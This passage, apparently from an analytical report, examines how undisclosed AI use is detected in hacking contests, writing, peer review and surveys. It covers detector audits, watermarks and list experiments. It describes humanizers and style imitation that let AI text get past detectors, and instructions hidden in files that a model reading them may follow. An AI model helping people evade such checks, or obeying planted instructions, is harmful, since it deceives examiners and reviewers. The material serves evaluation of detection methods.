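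Some appeals gave partial confirmation. A few teams said they hadn't read the rule, and in others most members had followed it while a few cheated and lied to their teammates. RITSEC's challenges lead believed that Anthropic employees ran one of the banned teams and that employees of the Chinese company Z.ai ran another. The Z.ai team identified itself when it asked to be let back in. Someone at Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and promised new safeguards. The challenges lead is the only source for these exchanges, but the companies could easily have denied them.

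BYUCTF, run by students at Brigham Young University, also banned AI completely in 2026. The organisers expected to ban five to seven of the top 25 teams, according to *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (camel4.dev, 2026), written by one of them. Instead, they banned the first 21. After banning another seven, they had found only two clean teams. They had to ban 65 teams in total to fill a top ten. If they worked straight down the table, they banned 65 of the first 75 teams, or 87%.

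The 65 bans cover every kind of cheating, including sharing flags, so they don't show that 87% of leading teams used AI. The organiser says the most common kind they detected was registering a second team to get around the limit on guesses in challenges that involve searching public information. AI use was often "pretty hard to prove". Most of these bans were for one member's cheating, so the share of individual players who cheated could be much lower. The organisers did not publish the list of banned teams, partly to protect the honest members, so outsiders can't check the 87% figure.

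### Separate divisions and recorded use

Organisers who can't reliably detect AI can let its users compete legitimately. KalmarCTF did this shortly before RITSEC's contest by letting teams that declared little use of language models appear on a separate scoreboard, which carried no prizes. Several players praised the idea in their comments on CTFtime (2026), but their praise doesn't show that every team told the truth.

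The University of Massachusetts contest went further by creating an "Old Fashioned" division. According to UMassCTF (2026), both divisions had the same challenges, but each had its own site for submitting flags. Only the regular division, which allowed autonomous agents, had prizes. Teams in the Old Fashioned division could still earn points towards their world ranking by submitting the same flags in the regular division. A team that wanted to use agents could therefore do so openly in the regular division and earn prizes and points there. Cheating in the Old Fashioned division would only improve its place on an unofficial table.

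UMassCTF relied on an honour system and rejected monitoring software as too invasive. Its Old Fashioned division banned only agents that solve a challenge with no meaningful human involvement. UMassCTF encouraged players in this division to ask chatbots questions and have them write and debug code. The division was therefore not a human-only group, and comparing the two divisions would mean comparing some AI assistance with more of it.

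In May 2026, the Canadian contest NorthSec tried recording AI use. *Chain of Thought F***s everybody* (Apvrille and Cauquil, 2026) describes two methods. Players who found a flag with AI could say so in their feedback on the challenge, or have the AI report the flag through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a standard way for models to operate other software. The second method is convenient for agents because they can submit flags directly. But cryptax points out that players can still submit an AI's flag by hand, and that neither method makes clear how to record a challenge on which AI "helped a bit".

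Players' reports of their AI use may be unreliable. At cryptax's contest, Ph0wn, players say publicly that they never use AI or use it only for side questions, while organisers see it on most screens. cryptax thinks most of these players aren't lying, but have convinced themselves that they did the hard part. Reports about particular challenges also conflict. On one pair of challenges, one team said AI had solved everything automatically and three said it hadn't helped at all. These answers might all be true, since the teams had different tools and skills.

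*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes an international competition in which teams had to use AI and submit their conversations or their agents' logs. A team received no points for a challenge if its record showed a correct flag but not the steps that led to it. This check works because the organisers wanted teams to use AI, so teams had no reason to hide it. It can't be applied to a human-only team, which has no such record to submit.

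AtCoder plans to divide its long heuristic contests into a Human Only Division and a With AI Division. Under its proposal, both divisions would work on the same problem and share a table of standings, with each name marked by division. Each division would have its own ratings. The With AI Division would allow ordinary AI services but not specialised systems such as ALE-Agent. That system beat 804 human participants to win an AtCoder heuristic contest, using $1,300 of computing, according to its developer, Sakana AI. In August 2026, AtCoder confirmed that it planned to introduce the divisions but had to change its contest system first. It does not appear to have announced a start date since.

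Separate ratings remove one reason to cheat, since contestants who enjoy working with AI can do so openly and still be ranked. But as more people use AI, employers may come to value a high human-only rating more, which could give someone in the middle of the With AI table a reason to use the same tools secretly to reach the top of the human-only table. UMassCTF could leave its human division almost unpoliced because there was nothing to win, but AtCoder's ratings have value, so AtCoder will still need to look for hidden AI use, with the same weak evidence as before. It is considering a human-only format for its on-site contests, where supervision would be easier.

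### NeuroGrid as an accidental uplift study

When a contest has separate tracks for people with and without AI, the difference between their results looks like a measurement of uplift. In Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest in November 2025, AI and human-only teams attempted the same 36 challenges over 72 hours. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that 87 of the 120 active AI teams (72.5%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 of the 958 active human-only teams (46.0%). The gap is 26.5 percentage points. With this many teams, chance alone would rarely shift it by more than about nine points.

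The bigger problem is that teams chose their own track. An AI team had to connect an agent to the contest before it could do anything, which probably put off people who were only curious. A human-only team could open an easy challenge, try one answer and leave. If AI made no difference, but 73% of the AI teams and only 46% of the human-only teams were committed enough to solve something, the results would be the same as the ones observed. Random assignment, as in RAND's later hacking trial, is meant to prevent such differences in commitment between the groups.

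The human-only teams may also have used AI, and the report's note on methods describes no check for this. According to Hack The Box's *MCP Server options for admins*, organisers can switch off the platform's official connection for models, but this wouldn't stop anyone pasting a challenge into a chatbot. If a fifth of the human-only teams had secretly used AI and done as well as the AI teams, the others would have had a success rate of only about 39%, and the true gap would have been 33 points. Hidden AI use makes the gap look too small, while self-selection probably makes it look too large. Nobody knows how large either effect was, so they may not cancel out.

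The AI teams also did not all receive the same amount of human help. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an entry that began with a free model on six machines and solved eight challenges. 0ca then moved through stronger models and four more set-ups, one of them more interactive, and finished fifth. 0ca solved nothing by hand, but monitored the agents and prompted them to try something else when they gave up. This is closer to a test of what AI can do under light supervision than of how much it helps a person. On another AI team, the people might have done most of the thinking.

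Hack The Box sells training and wrote the report for executives who buy it. The report's most prominent figure, a solve rate 3.2 times as high for AI teams, depends heavily on how the company calculated it. For each challenge, the company divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human-only teams' rate, then averaged these ratios. This method gives a lot of weight to hard challenges that few teams solved. For example, if AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and another 5% of the time, while human-only teams solve them 20% and 1% of the time, the ratios are 2 and 5. Their average is 3.5, although the AI teams' overall solve rate is only 2.1 times as high. In the actual results, the share of teams that solved at least one challenge was only about 1.6 times as high for AI teams.

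The report also finds that the AI advantage shrinks to 1.69 times among the top 5% of each group, and that the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges while the best AI team solved 32. But the top 5% is about 48 human-only teams and six AI teams, and having 958 teams rather than 120 makes the human-only group more likely to include an exceptional one. 0ca independently confirms that three challenges were not solved by any AI team. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* repeats most of the company's figures without checking them, but differs on speed. It reports that AI teams were marginally slower on average across all teams that solved something, while the company's report says they were 43% faster by median time.

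### People with AI and agents alone

A smaller contest gives a better view of how people work with AI. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), from William & Mary and IBM, studied 41 of the 95 players at a 24-hour on-campus event. They gave the 41 players an assistant that recorded all 2,299 messages exchanged with it. They also ran autonomous agents on the same 17 challenges, which were new, so neither the players nor the models could have seen published solutions.

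Many players planned to cooperate with the assistant but handed it whole tasks as the pressure grew. Experts gave it more technical detail and got better results, while novices often repeated a request in the hope of a better answer. But some novices used it to learn what they needed and solved challenges they could not otherwise have approached. Players who knew little about hacking but a lot about AI scored competitively, so an uplift study's results could vary considerably with its participants' experience with AI.

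The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams, at a cost of $96.32. Tang and colleagues conclude that poor instructions from people often limited the results more than the model's reasoning did. That is plausible, but this agent was the best of 12 combinations of software and model, and someone who had to pick one in advance might have done worse. The 41 players had the AI assistant, so the study compares agents with teams that included AI users and can't show how those players would have done without it. To measure that, the researchers would have needed to randomly assign some of them to spend the 24 hours without AI.

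## How reliably AI-made work can be recognised

People who mark coursework or judge stories and grant proposals usually have only the finished text, whereas organisers of a hacking contest can also see when each flag arrived. In May 2026 readers accused a writer of using AI for a story that went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The magazine Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether an AI had written it, and many people mocked this as naive. The author was later cleared of misconduct. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) argues that Granta asked only a few months too early, because the newest general-purpose models now recognise AI writing about as well as software built for the purpose.

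An examiner can check whether AI wrote a text by scoring how predictable its words are, running a classifier trained on human and AI writing, or looking for a watermark added by the model's provider.

### Predictability scores and classifiers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then picks one, usually a likely one. A tester can run the same calculation on an existing text to find how probable each word was, given the words before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. If three successive words had probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 1.54 and the perplexity is 4.6. Low perplexity means that the words were easy to predict, which is typical of AI text, but also of laboratory protocols and of people writing in a second language with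 a small vocabulary.

Predictability scores are weak on their own. On the benchmark in *MELD* (2026), two well-known scores, GLTR and Binoculars, caught 46% and 70% of undisguised AI text, respectively, with thresholds set to flag 1% of human text. Such scores are even weaker on short passages, because a few odd words can swing the average. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) tested three of them on passages of 10 to 200 tokens, and none caught 80% of the AI text at any of those lengths. The simplest score would need about 1,100 tokens, or roughly 800 words, to reach 80%. Thresholds also don't carry over from one length to another. A Binoculars threshold set to flag 5% of human passages of 200 tokens flagged 29% of human passages of 10 tokens.

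A classifier learns the difference from examples instead. Its developer collects text that people wrote before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, has models write matching texts, and trains a neural network to tell the two apart. The network gives each new text a score, and the developer chooses the score above which a text counts as AI. The developer can also run the classifier on more human writing and retrain it on the passages it wrongly flags. The research group Epoch AI reports that the maker of Pangram, a leading commercial detector, credits this step for the detector's low false positive rate. The classifier that *MELD* introduces caught 99% of AI text at the threshold where Binoculars caught 70%.

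### What the audits found

Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an older free one in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They took 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, from novels, news, blogs, résumés and two kinds of review, and had four models write a counterpart to each. Of the commercial detectors, Pangram did best, wrongly flagging at most 0.75% of human passages in any genre and missing at most 2% of AI passages. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged up to 2.4% of human passages and missed up to 7% of AI passages. The free detector flagged more than half of the human passages in most genres.

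Those headline figures are optimistic, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same passages they then tested. For Pangram, the best threshold on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, which no examiner could have known in advance. They also report results at a fixed threshold of 0.5, where Pangram flagged no human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of AI passages, depending on the model, so its accuracy depended little on tuning. At that threshold, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, compared with no more than about 4% in any genre after tuning.

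The models in that audit are now old. Epoch AI tested the same three detectors, as available in June 2026, on text from newer models, using passages of about 500 words. The 495 human passages came from 99 well-known bloggers, short-fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. All three detectors caught at least 99% of the AI passages when the prompt was a plain request such as "Write a short story about a lost dog".

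A detector that makes no errors on 495 passages could still have a false positive rate of about 0.6%, so larger samples are needed to support the vendors' claims. In *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026) put the false positive rate of the company's newer version at 0.0041%, or about one text in 24,000. Outside researchers found a similarly low rate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), where Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period before AI text was common.

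Desai and colleagues gave ten general-purpose models a short prompt and one document at a time, without web access, and compared them with Pangram 4.1. On 36,427 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Among 9,687 English texts known to be written by people, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. General-purpose models have only recently become this good. On a smaller sample, where models had to identify both who wrote the text and who supplied the ideas, GPT-4o from 2024 got both answers right for 27% of documents and Claude Fable 5.2 for 91%. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram's maker, but that gives no obvious reason to overstate how well competing models perform.

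Award bodies that judge entries anonymously should be careful about asking a model whether a human wrote a story, because judges may also learn who the author is. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews from 2020, none of which had been published.

All these false positive rates may be too low for recent writing, because researchers mostly measure them on text from before ChatGPT, the only text certain to be human. People have now been reading AI prose for four years, and it has probably influenced how some of them write. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that even spoken language has shifted since ChatGPT's release. Go has the same problem, since professionals who study with programs now play more like them. Desai and colleagues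 found that Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, about 50 times its rate on the older texts. Some of those articles may be AI-written ones that Pangram missed, but nobody can check.

AI use is still harder to detect in short answers than in essays. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found false positive rates of up to 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, and GPTZero missed more than 10% of AI passages in many categories. *SnapJudge* (2026), which tested detectors on mathematical writing, also found that Pangram 4's performance depends heavily on length. Language matters too, as Pangram 4 caught only 71% of the AI writing in the non-English benchmark texts in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*.

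### Edited and disguised text

Few people who use AI on work they care about submit its first answer unchanged. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash produce several versions of each of 642 published abstracts. They then ran the texts through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to get it past detectors. The table shows the share of texts flagged for the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which predate modern language models.

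| Version of the abstract | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten by AI from the abstract alone | 64% | 38% |
| Rewritten by AI with the article as context | 80% | 45% |
| Written afresh by AI from the article | 97% | 84% |
| AI versions after the humanizer | 1.5% | 4% |

Karr and colleagues treat the second row as honest editing and conclude that it carries a higher risk of punishment than deliberate evasion. The comparison with the last row reflects very badly on the detector, but "honest editing" is a generous description. Their prompt told the model to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something, which goes well beyond fixing grammar. The 64% would be the detector's sensitivity under the Nebula Awards' total ban, but its false positive rate under a rule that allows polishing.

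Detection rates vary widely when AI has only edited a text. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged 55% of a set of student essays after a model had made only minor corrections, and 94% after a full rewrite that kept the content. On a different set of texts, *SnapJudge* reports that the open detector EditLens flagged 8% of passages with the slightest polishing and 65% of those with major polishing. These detectors disagree partly because their makers define AI text differently. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found high false positive rates, even for Pangram, when the definition of AI text differed from the one a detector was built for.

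Organisations with different rules could use the same detector if its output is graded. Pangram Labs (2026) reports a score from 0 to 1 and calls a text lightly AI-assisted above 0.25, moderately assisted above 0.5 and AI from 0.75. SFWA could act on anything above 0.25, and an agency that permits editing could ignore everything below 0.75. The lower threshold leads to more false accusations. Some detectors return a "mixed" verdict, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that counting mixed verdicts as AI made Pangram's false positive rate much higher on essays from before ChatGPT.

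The evidence conflicts on how well humanizers evade detectors. When Jabarian and Imas ran AI passages through StealthGPT, GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. A year later, Undetectable AI evaded both detectors in Karr and colleagues' test. Pangram has since released new versions, and in Rajendhran and colleagues' test, humanized and adversarial texts lowered Pangram 4's detection rate by only about five percentage points on average. Each result applies only to the versions of the detector and humanizer tested. Karr and colleagues also didn't check whether the disguised abstracts still made scientific sense, and some that evaded detection might not have.

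Someone who cheats may not need a special tool to avoid detection. Epoch AI showed each model five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The detectors missed 10% to 18% of the results, and 24% to 29% of those in scientific prose. Pangram missed 16 of 33 passages in which Gemini imitated a scientist. A student could give a model five of her own essays in the same way, and the result would also look more like her usual work to a teacher who knows her writing.

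### Non-native writers

The best-known criticism of detectors is that they wrongly flag the work of people who write English as a second language. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but very few of the essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors relied largely on how predictable the text was, and when the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the rate fell to about 12%.

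The 61% figure shouldn't be applied to current detectors. Trained classifiers do not depend on perplexity alone, and their overall false positive rates are now so low that a disparity of that size would be hard to miss. But the audits by Epoch AI and by Jabarian and Imas did not test non-native writers separately. Pangram Labs says its May 2026 version reduced false positives on non-native writers' English, which implies that earlier versions produced some. Its announcement also acknowledged slightly more false positives on human text that had been through Google Translate. A school with many international students would do well to test a detector on those students' pre-2022 essays before relying on it.

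Recent evidence about other groups is even scarcer. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to identify GPT-2 text, so it is little guide to the detectors now on sale.

Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Greater AI use in theology is a simpler explanation for this gap than the bias between academic fields that Karr and colleagues also suspect. They point out that detector scores rise with long and academic words, but Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which presumably used such words too.

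### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal deliberately added to text, so detecting it doesn't depend on guessing from style. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described the standard method. Before the model chooses a token, a secret formula uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into favoured and unfavoured tokens. The software then slightly raises the scores of the favoured ones. The model usually picks a favoured token when several would do equally well, but it still picks an unfavoured one when nothing else makes sense, so the text reads normally.

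Someone who knows the formula can rebuild the lists later, without the model, and count the favoured tokens. A person who knows nothing about the lists will hit favoured tokens only by chance. The test is

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

where T is the number of tokens tested, G is the number of them that were favoured, and g is the share of the vocabulary that the formula favours each time. The product gT is therefore the number of favoured tokens to expect from a human writer, and the square root is its standard deviation.

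If a watermark favours half the vocabulary, a 200-token text by a human writer should contain about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.1. In their experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found about 160 in watermarked texts of this length, a z-score of (160 − 100)/7.1, or 8.5. With a threshold of 4, which a human text should pass about once in 32,000 times, they caught 98.4% of the watermarked texts.

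If a student rewrites the second half in her own words, the first half still has about 80 favoured tokens and the second has 50 by chance, so G is 130 and z is 4.2, just over the threshold. If she instead has a model without a watermark paraphrase the whole text, G falls to about 100 and z to about zero.

As in chess, the bell curve is only an approximation. If a favoured pair of words such as "Barack Obama" appears ten times, the test counts it ten times, although it is one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each pair once. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the test wrongly flagged more texts than the formula predicts, and *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) confirmed that scores for unwatermarked text don't follow the standard curve. Before punishing people on a z-score of 4, a body should check how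 often human texts reach it, as Regan does with resampled chess games. Computer code is harder to watermark, since the next token in a simple loop, for example, is nearly fixed and the watermark can barely influence it.

The main limitation of watermarking is that only whoever runs the model can add the watermark, because it works by changing how the model picks its words, so an exam board can't add one to an essay it receives. Google has used a text watermark, SynthID, in Gemini. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, OpenAI had not released one, and said it was wary of stigmatising people such as non-native speakers who rely on AI to improve their writing. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a watermark. A low z-score is therefore very weak evidence that a person wrote the text, although a high one is excellent evidence that a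 particular provider's model did.

### Instructions hidden from people

Whoever sets a task can sometimes plant their own signal for detecting AI use. If the task is a file or a web page, they can add an instruction in white text on a white background. People don't see it, but a model that reads the page may follow it.

Rilla and colleagues set a trap for AI-written answers in an online study. Sixteen participants (1.6%) included the irrelevant word "hazelnut" in their answers, and an automated bot check would have found only two of them. The trap also missed some, since a few other participants passed every check but gave identical nonsensical answers. In an earlier pilot without such measures, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, though this doesn't prove they used AI.

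The machine-learning conference ICML used the method on its own reviewers in 2026. It hid instructions in the submitted papers that told a model to include certain phrases in its review. The conference rejected 497 papers connected with reviewers who had agreed not to use language models but whose reviews contained the planted phrases. Like the invented flags at RITSEC, this mostly catches people who paste in a file and don't read the answer closely. A careful cheat can delete the phrases, and Rilla and colleagues warn that newer agents increasingly detect such traps. But the false positive rate can be very low, because hardly anyone writes two randomly chosen phrases by accident, and organisers can use the method without an AI company's help.

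### What human judges notice

In 2024 Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading reported submitting AI-written answers for 33 invented students to the university's own take-home psychology exams. The markers, who did not know about the experiment, raised no concern about 94% of the submissions, and the AI-written answers scored on average about half a grade higher than the real students' work. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and today's models would presumably do better. Because the markers were not looking for AI, the 6% they flagged is a fair measure of detection in routine marking but does not show how much an alert reader could detect.

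Alert and experienced readers can recognise AI-written text very reliably. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people who often use language models for writing to judge 300 articles, half of them AI-written. The majority verdict of five such readers was wrong on only one article. People who rarely used the models did little better than guessing. Jabarian and Imas accept that experts can do this but think it can't scale to the volume of text that needs checking. A prize could hire five readers for each book on a shortlist of ten, but an exam board could not do the same for a million scripts.

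Most people who have to decide in practice fall somewhere between the Reading markers and these experts. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from paid online workers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. Nearly two-thirds of the 44 had relied on an AI-like style, as many had relied on suspiciously fast completion, and only five people had used detection software. Researchers with more than five years' experience reported seeing AI answers more often than those with one or two, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had missed them.

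Two photography competitions are better evidence that judges trust the entry form than that they can't recognise AI images. In 2023 Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards with an AI-generated black-and-white picture of two women, then refused the prize and said he had entered to test whether competitions were prepared. The organisers answered that he had told them about the AI before they announced the result. If so, they knew AI was involved, though they may have misunderstood how much it had done. A year later Miles Astray entered a real photograph of a flamingo, its head tucked out of sight, in the AI category of the 1839 Awards. The jury placed it third and it won the public vote before he revealed that it was real and the organisers disqualified it. The jurors had no reason to ask whether a picture in the AI category came from a camera.

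### AI text in peer reviews and grant applications

It is possible to estimate how much of a group of texts is AI-written without judging any single text. Liang and colleagues, some of whom had tested the TOEFL essays, did this in 2024 for peer reviews at several AI conferences. They treated the reviews as a mixture of human and AI writing and estimated the share of each from how often certain words appeared. By their estimate, a model had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text.

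Later figures are higher. In November 2025, Pangram's maker estimated that AI had fully written 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another large AI conference. Desai and colleagues report that Pangram flagged 770 (49%) of 1,559 recent reviews from 47 journals that publish their reviews. The three figures can't be read as a trend, since they come from different fields and count different things, and the 47 journals weren't chosen to represent science as a whole. But with a false positive rate well under 1%, error can't explain much of the 49%. A large share of these reviewers let a model write their sentences, though some may have given it detailed notes first.

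Grant applications are harder to study because agencies keep them confidential. Qian and colleagues (2026) obtained proposals to the NIH and the US National Science Foundation from two large universities, and examined published awards from both agencies. AI use rose sharply from 2023, and applicants split into those who barely used it and those who used it a lot. Proposals with more AI text were closer in content to work the agencies had recently funded. At the NIH, they were also somewhat more likely to be funded, but this doesn't show that AI helped, because early adopters may differ from other applicants in other ways. The study estimated AI use from wording, whereas the NIH's rule against applications "substantially developed by AI" rests on a concern about whose ideas they contain.

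### Wording and ideas

In August 2026 the AI detector Pangram flagged an article in *The Wall Street Journal* by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. "Of course I used AI," he replied. The newspaper's opinion editor defended him, saying the argument was Druckenmiller's own. The detector and the editor could both be right, because the detector tests whether AI produced the wording, not whose argument it is.

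Rajendhran and colleagues tried to build a detector that could answer the editor's question. They had models reduce a million web documents to outlines, which list in paraphrase what each passage does and says. They then trained a classifier called IdeaLens on the outlines instead of the text, so that it had to rely on the content rather than the original wording. They took the labels from Pangram, assuming that in most documents the same source supplied both the words and the ideas.

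They then tested documents whose ideas and wording came from different sources. IdeaLens flagged 95% of the documents that models wrote from only a topic, but 7% of those that models wrote from a complete human outline. Pangram 4 still flagged 92% of the outline-based documents. For the reverse case, 17 computer scientists wrote 50 stories in their own words from outlines of AI-written stories. IdeaLens flagged 68% of these and Pangram 8%. In Desai and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5.2 traced the ideas in this kind of human-written story to AI 98% of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon did so only 30% of the time, so an award body's verdict could depend heavily on which model it used.

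Fifty short stories are a small basis for judging research proposals. A deeper problem is that IdeaLens tends to rate ideas as AI when their details could apply to almost anything, when their claims go beyond the evidence, or when they leave out costs and drawbacks. A scientist's own vague, overconfident plan fits that description, and a model's hypothesis may no longer fit it once a scientist adds the particular limitations of his laboratory. IdeaLens also flagged the ideas in Druckenmiller's article, but Rajendhran and colleagues rightly say that this is no direct evidence of how he wrote it.

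The first of the two imaginary NIH applicants had a model write up her own ideas, and the second wrote up a model's ideas himself. If Pangram treated their applications like the test documents, it would flag the first 92% of the time and the second 8%, which is close to the opposite of what a rule about original ideas requires. IdeaLens would do much better, flagging them 7% and 68% of the time, but it would still wrongly flag about one in 15 scientists who had done all their own thinking. If an applicant and a model would both have proposed the same obvious experiment, no one can tell from the finished text which of them thought of it first.

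## Declarations, working records and interviews

When the finished text doesn't show who thought of an experiment, an examiner can start by asking the applicant. The examiner can also inspect the working record, which is evidence of how the applicant made the work, such as drafts, keystrokes or chat logs. A third option is to have the applicant explain the work or do something similar again. All of these methods require the cooperation of someone who may have a reason to mislead.

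### Signing a declaration

The University of California, San Francisco's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires the principal investigator to sign a statement before the university sends an application to the NIH. The investigator certifies that the application is "my own original ideas and is not substantially developed by AI". The statement also covers each section separately.

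An investigator who signs the certificate can't later claim not to have known the rule, as some of the teams that RITSEC disqualified did, but the signature doesn't reveal how anyone wrote the application. The certificate also repeats the NIH's undefined word "substantially", so two scientists who had the same help could honestly disagree about whether they can sign. And a single signer vouches for text that several colleagues may have written.

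The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences has the right to request information, so it can ask a studio about a particular scene or voice, which is more useful than a general promise. However, somebody has to suspect the film first, and the studio holds most of the evidence and can choose what to hand over.

### How many people admit it

Scientific journals have tried declarations on a large scale. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had a policy on authors' use of AI in January 2025, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. Yet only 76 of the 75,172 papers it searched, all published since 2023, disclosed AI use. For early 2025, it estimates that about 40 papers showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed it.

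That ratio probably exaggerates how much authors conceal. He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements, but some journals collect them in a cover letter or submission form. Their estimate of AI use also can't distinguish a paper that AI rewrote from one where it only polished the grammar, and many authors may not think polishing is worth reporting.

Disclosure is also low at submission. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*, found that 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts disclosed AI use, while earlier studies suggested that 28% to 76% of authors used it. When the American Association for Cancer Research screened its submissions with Pangram's detector, fewer than 25% of authors had disclosed their AI use, although the publisher required them to, according to Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated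 Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

People also hide AI use outside journals. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 people who used language models said they had kept some of that use secret. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* describes a survey in which about 60% of students said they used AI, but the students estimated that 90% of their peers did. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to shame, which students mentioned in a follow-up survey. As KQED points out, students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI, so 90% isn't a reliable estimate of actual use.

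### Asking without exposing anyone

A list experiment estimates how many people in a group did something embarrassing without finding out who did it. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups and give both the same list of harmless statements, but add the sensitive statement to one group's list. Each person reports only how many statements are true of them, so researchers can't tell from an answer of "three" which three are true. If the groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their average counts is the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true.

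*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) reports a list experiment with Vietnamese undergraduates in May 2023. The researchers asked 457 students how many of four statements were true of them, such as having received the highest mark in a subject or planning to take a summer course. Another 467 students saw the same four statements plus one saying they had cheated in assignments or tests using ChatGPT. The average counts were 1.821 and 2.058, and the difference of 0.237 means that an estimated 23.7% had cheated. When the researchers asked the first group directly, only 9.6% admitted it.

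The method assumes that people count honestly and that the extra statement doesn't change how they answer the others. It also doesn't protect anyone for whom every statement is true, because the highest possible count reveals that the extra statement applies to them. Nguyen and Goto therefore included one harmless statement that most students would accept and another that most would reject.

Anonymity makes the estimate much less precise, because differences in people's answers to the harmless items add noise. The 23.7% has a standard error of 6.8 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 10% and 37%. The direct question had a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the list experiment would have needed roughly 24 times as many people to match that. Small subgroups can produce impossible results. Nguyen and Goto estimate that 33% of women in their later years of study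 had cheated, 43 points more than among newer female students, which implies a rate of about minus 10% for the newer students.

Most uplift studies are too small for list experiments. If researchers split a control group of 55 between two lists like these, the standard error would be about 28 percentage points.

List experiments also can't correct for people who don't think they broke a rule. Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, found almost the same gap among British students: 8.9% admitted to cheating when asked directly, compared with an estimated 21.9% in the list experiment. But another 9.4% of those asked directly said they had used AI and didn't know whether it was cheating. Although 85% of students thought they knew their university's rules, one student who had ChatGPT write an essay plan said this wasn't cheating, while another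 who asked it questions when stuck said it was.

The largest study of students has the same limitation. It used an indirect method to question more than 95,000 students at 20 American universities in spring 2024. At least 9% of those who used AI reported cheating with it. The lead researcher, Igor Chirikov, told UC Berkeley's Maya L. Kapoor that the figure was conservative because students had to recognise that their use wasn't allowed.

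People may also forget. In July 2026, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues surveyed 2,500 workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research (*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 2026). When asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help with a study at least once. The list experiment gave 14.2%, which isn't significantly different. But among 408 weekly ChatGPT users who let the researchers examine their chat histories, 68.4% had used it to help with a study.

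These are different people, and the 408 had completed an average of about 1,750 studies each, so they had many chances to use AI at least once. Even so, about 63% of the surveyed workers also used ChatGPT weekly. If that 63% behaved like the 408 and nobody else ever used AI, the true figure would be 43%, three times the list estimate. Someone who asked ChatGPT one question during one study two years ago may have forgotten it. Indirect questions can also confuse people or make a topic seem more sensitive, according to *The Social Desirability Atlas*.

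### Keystrokes and pasted text

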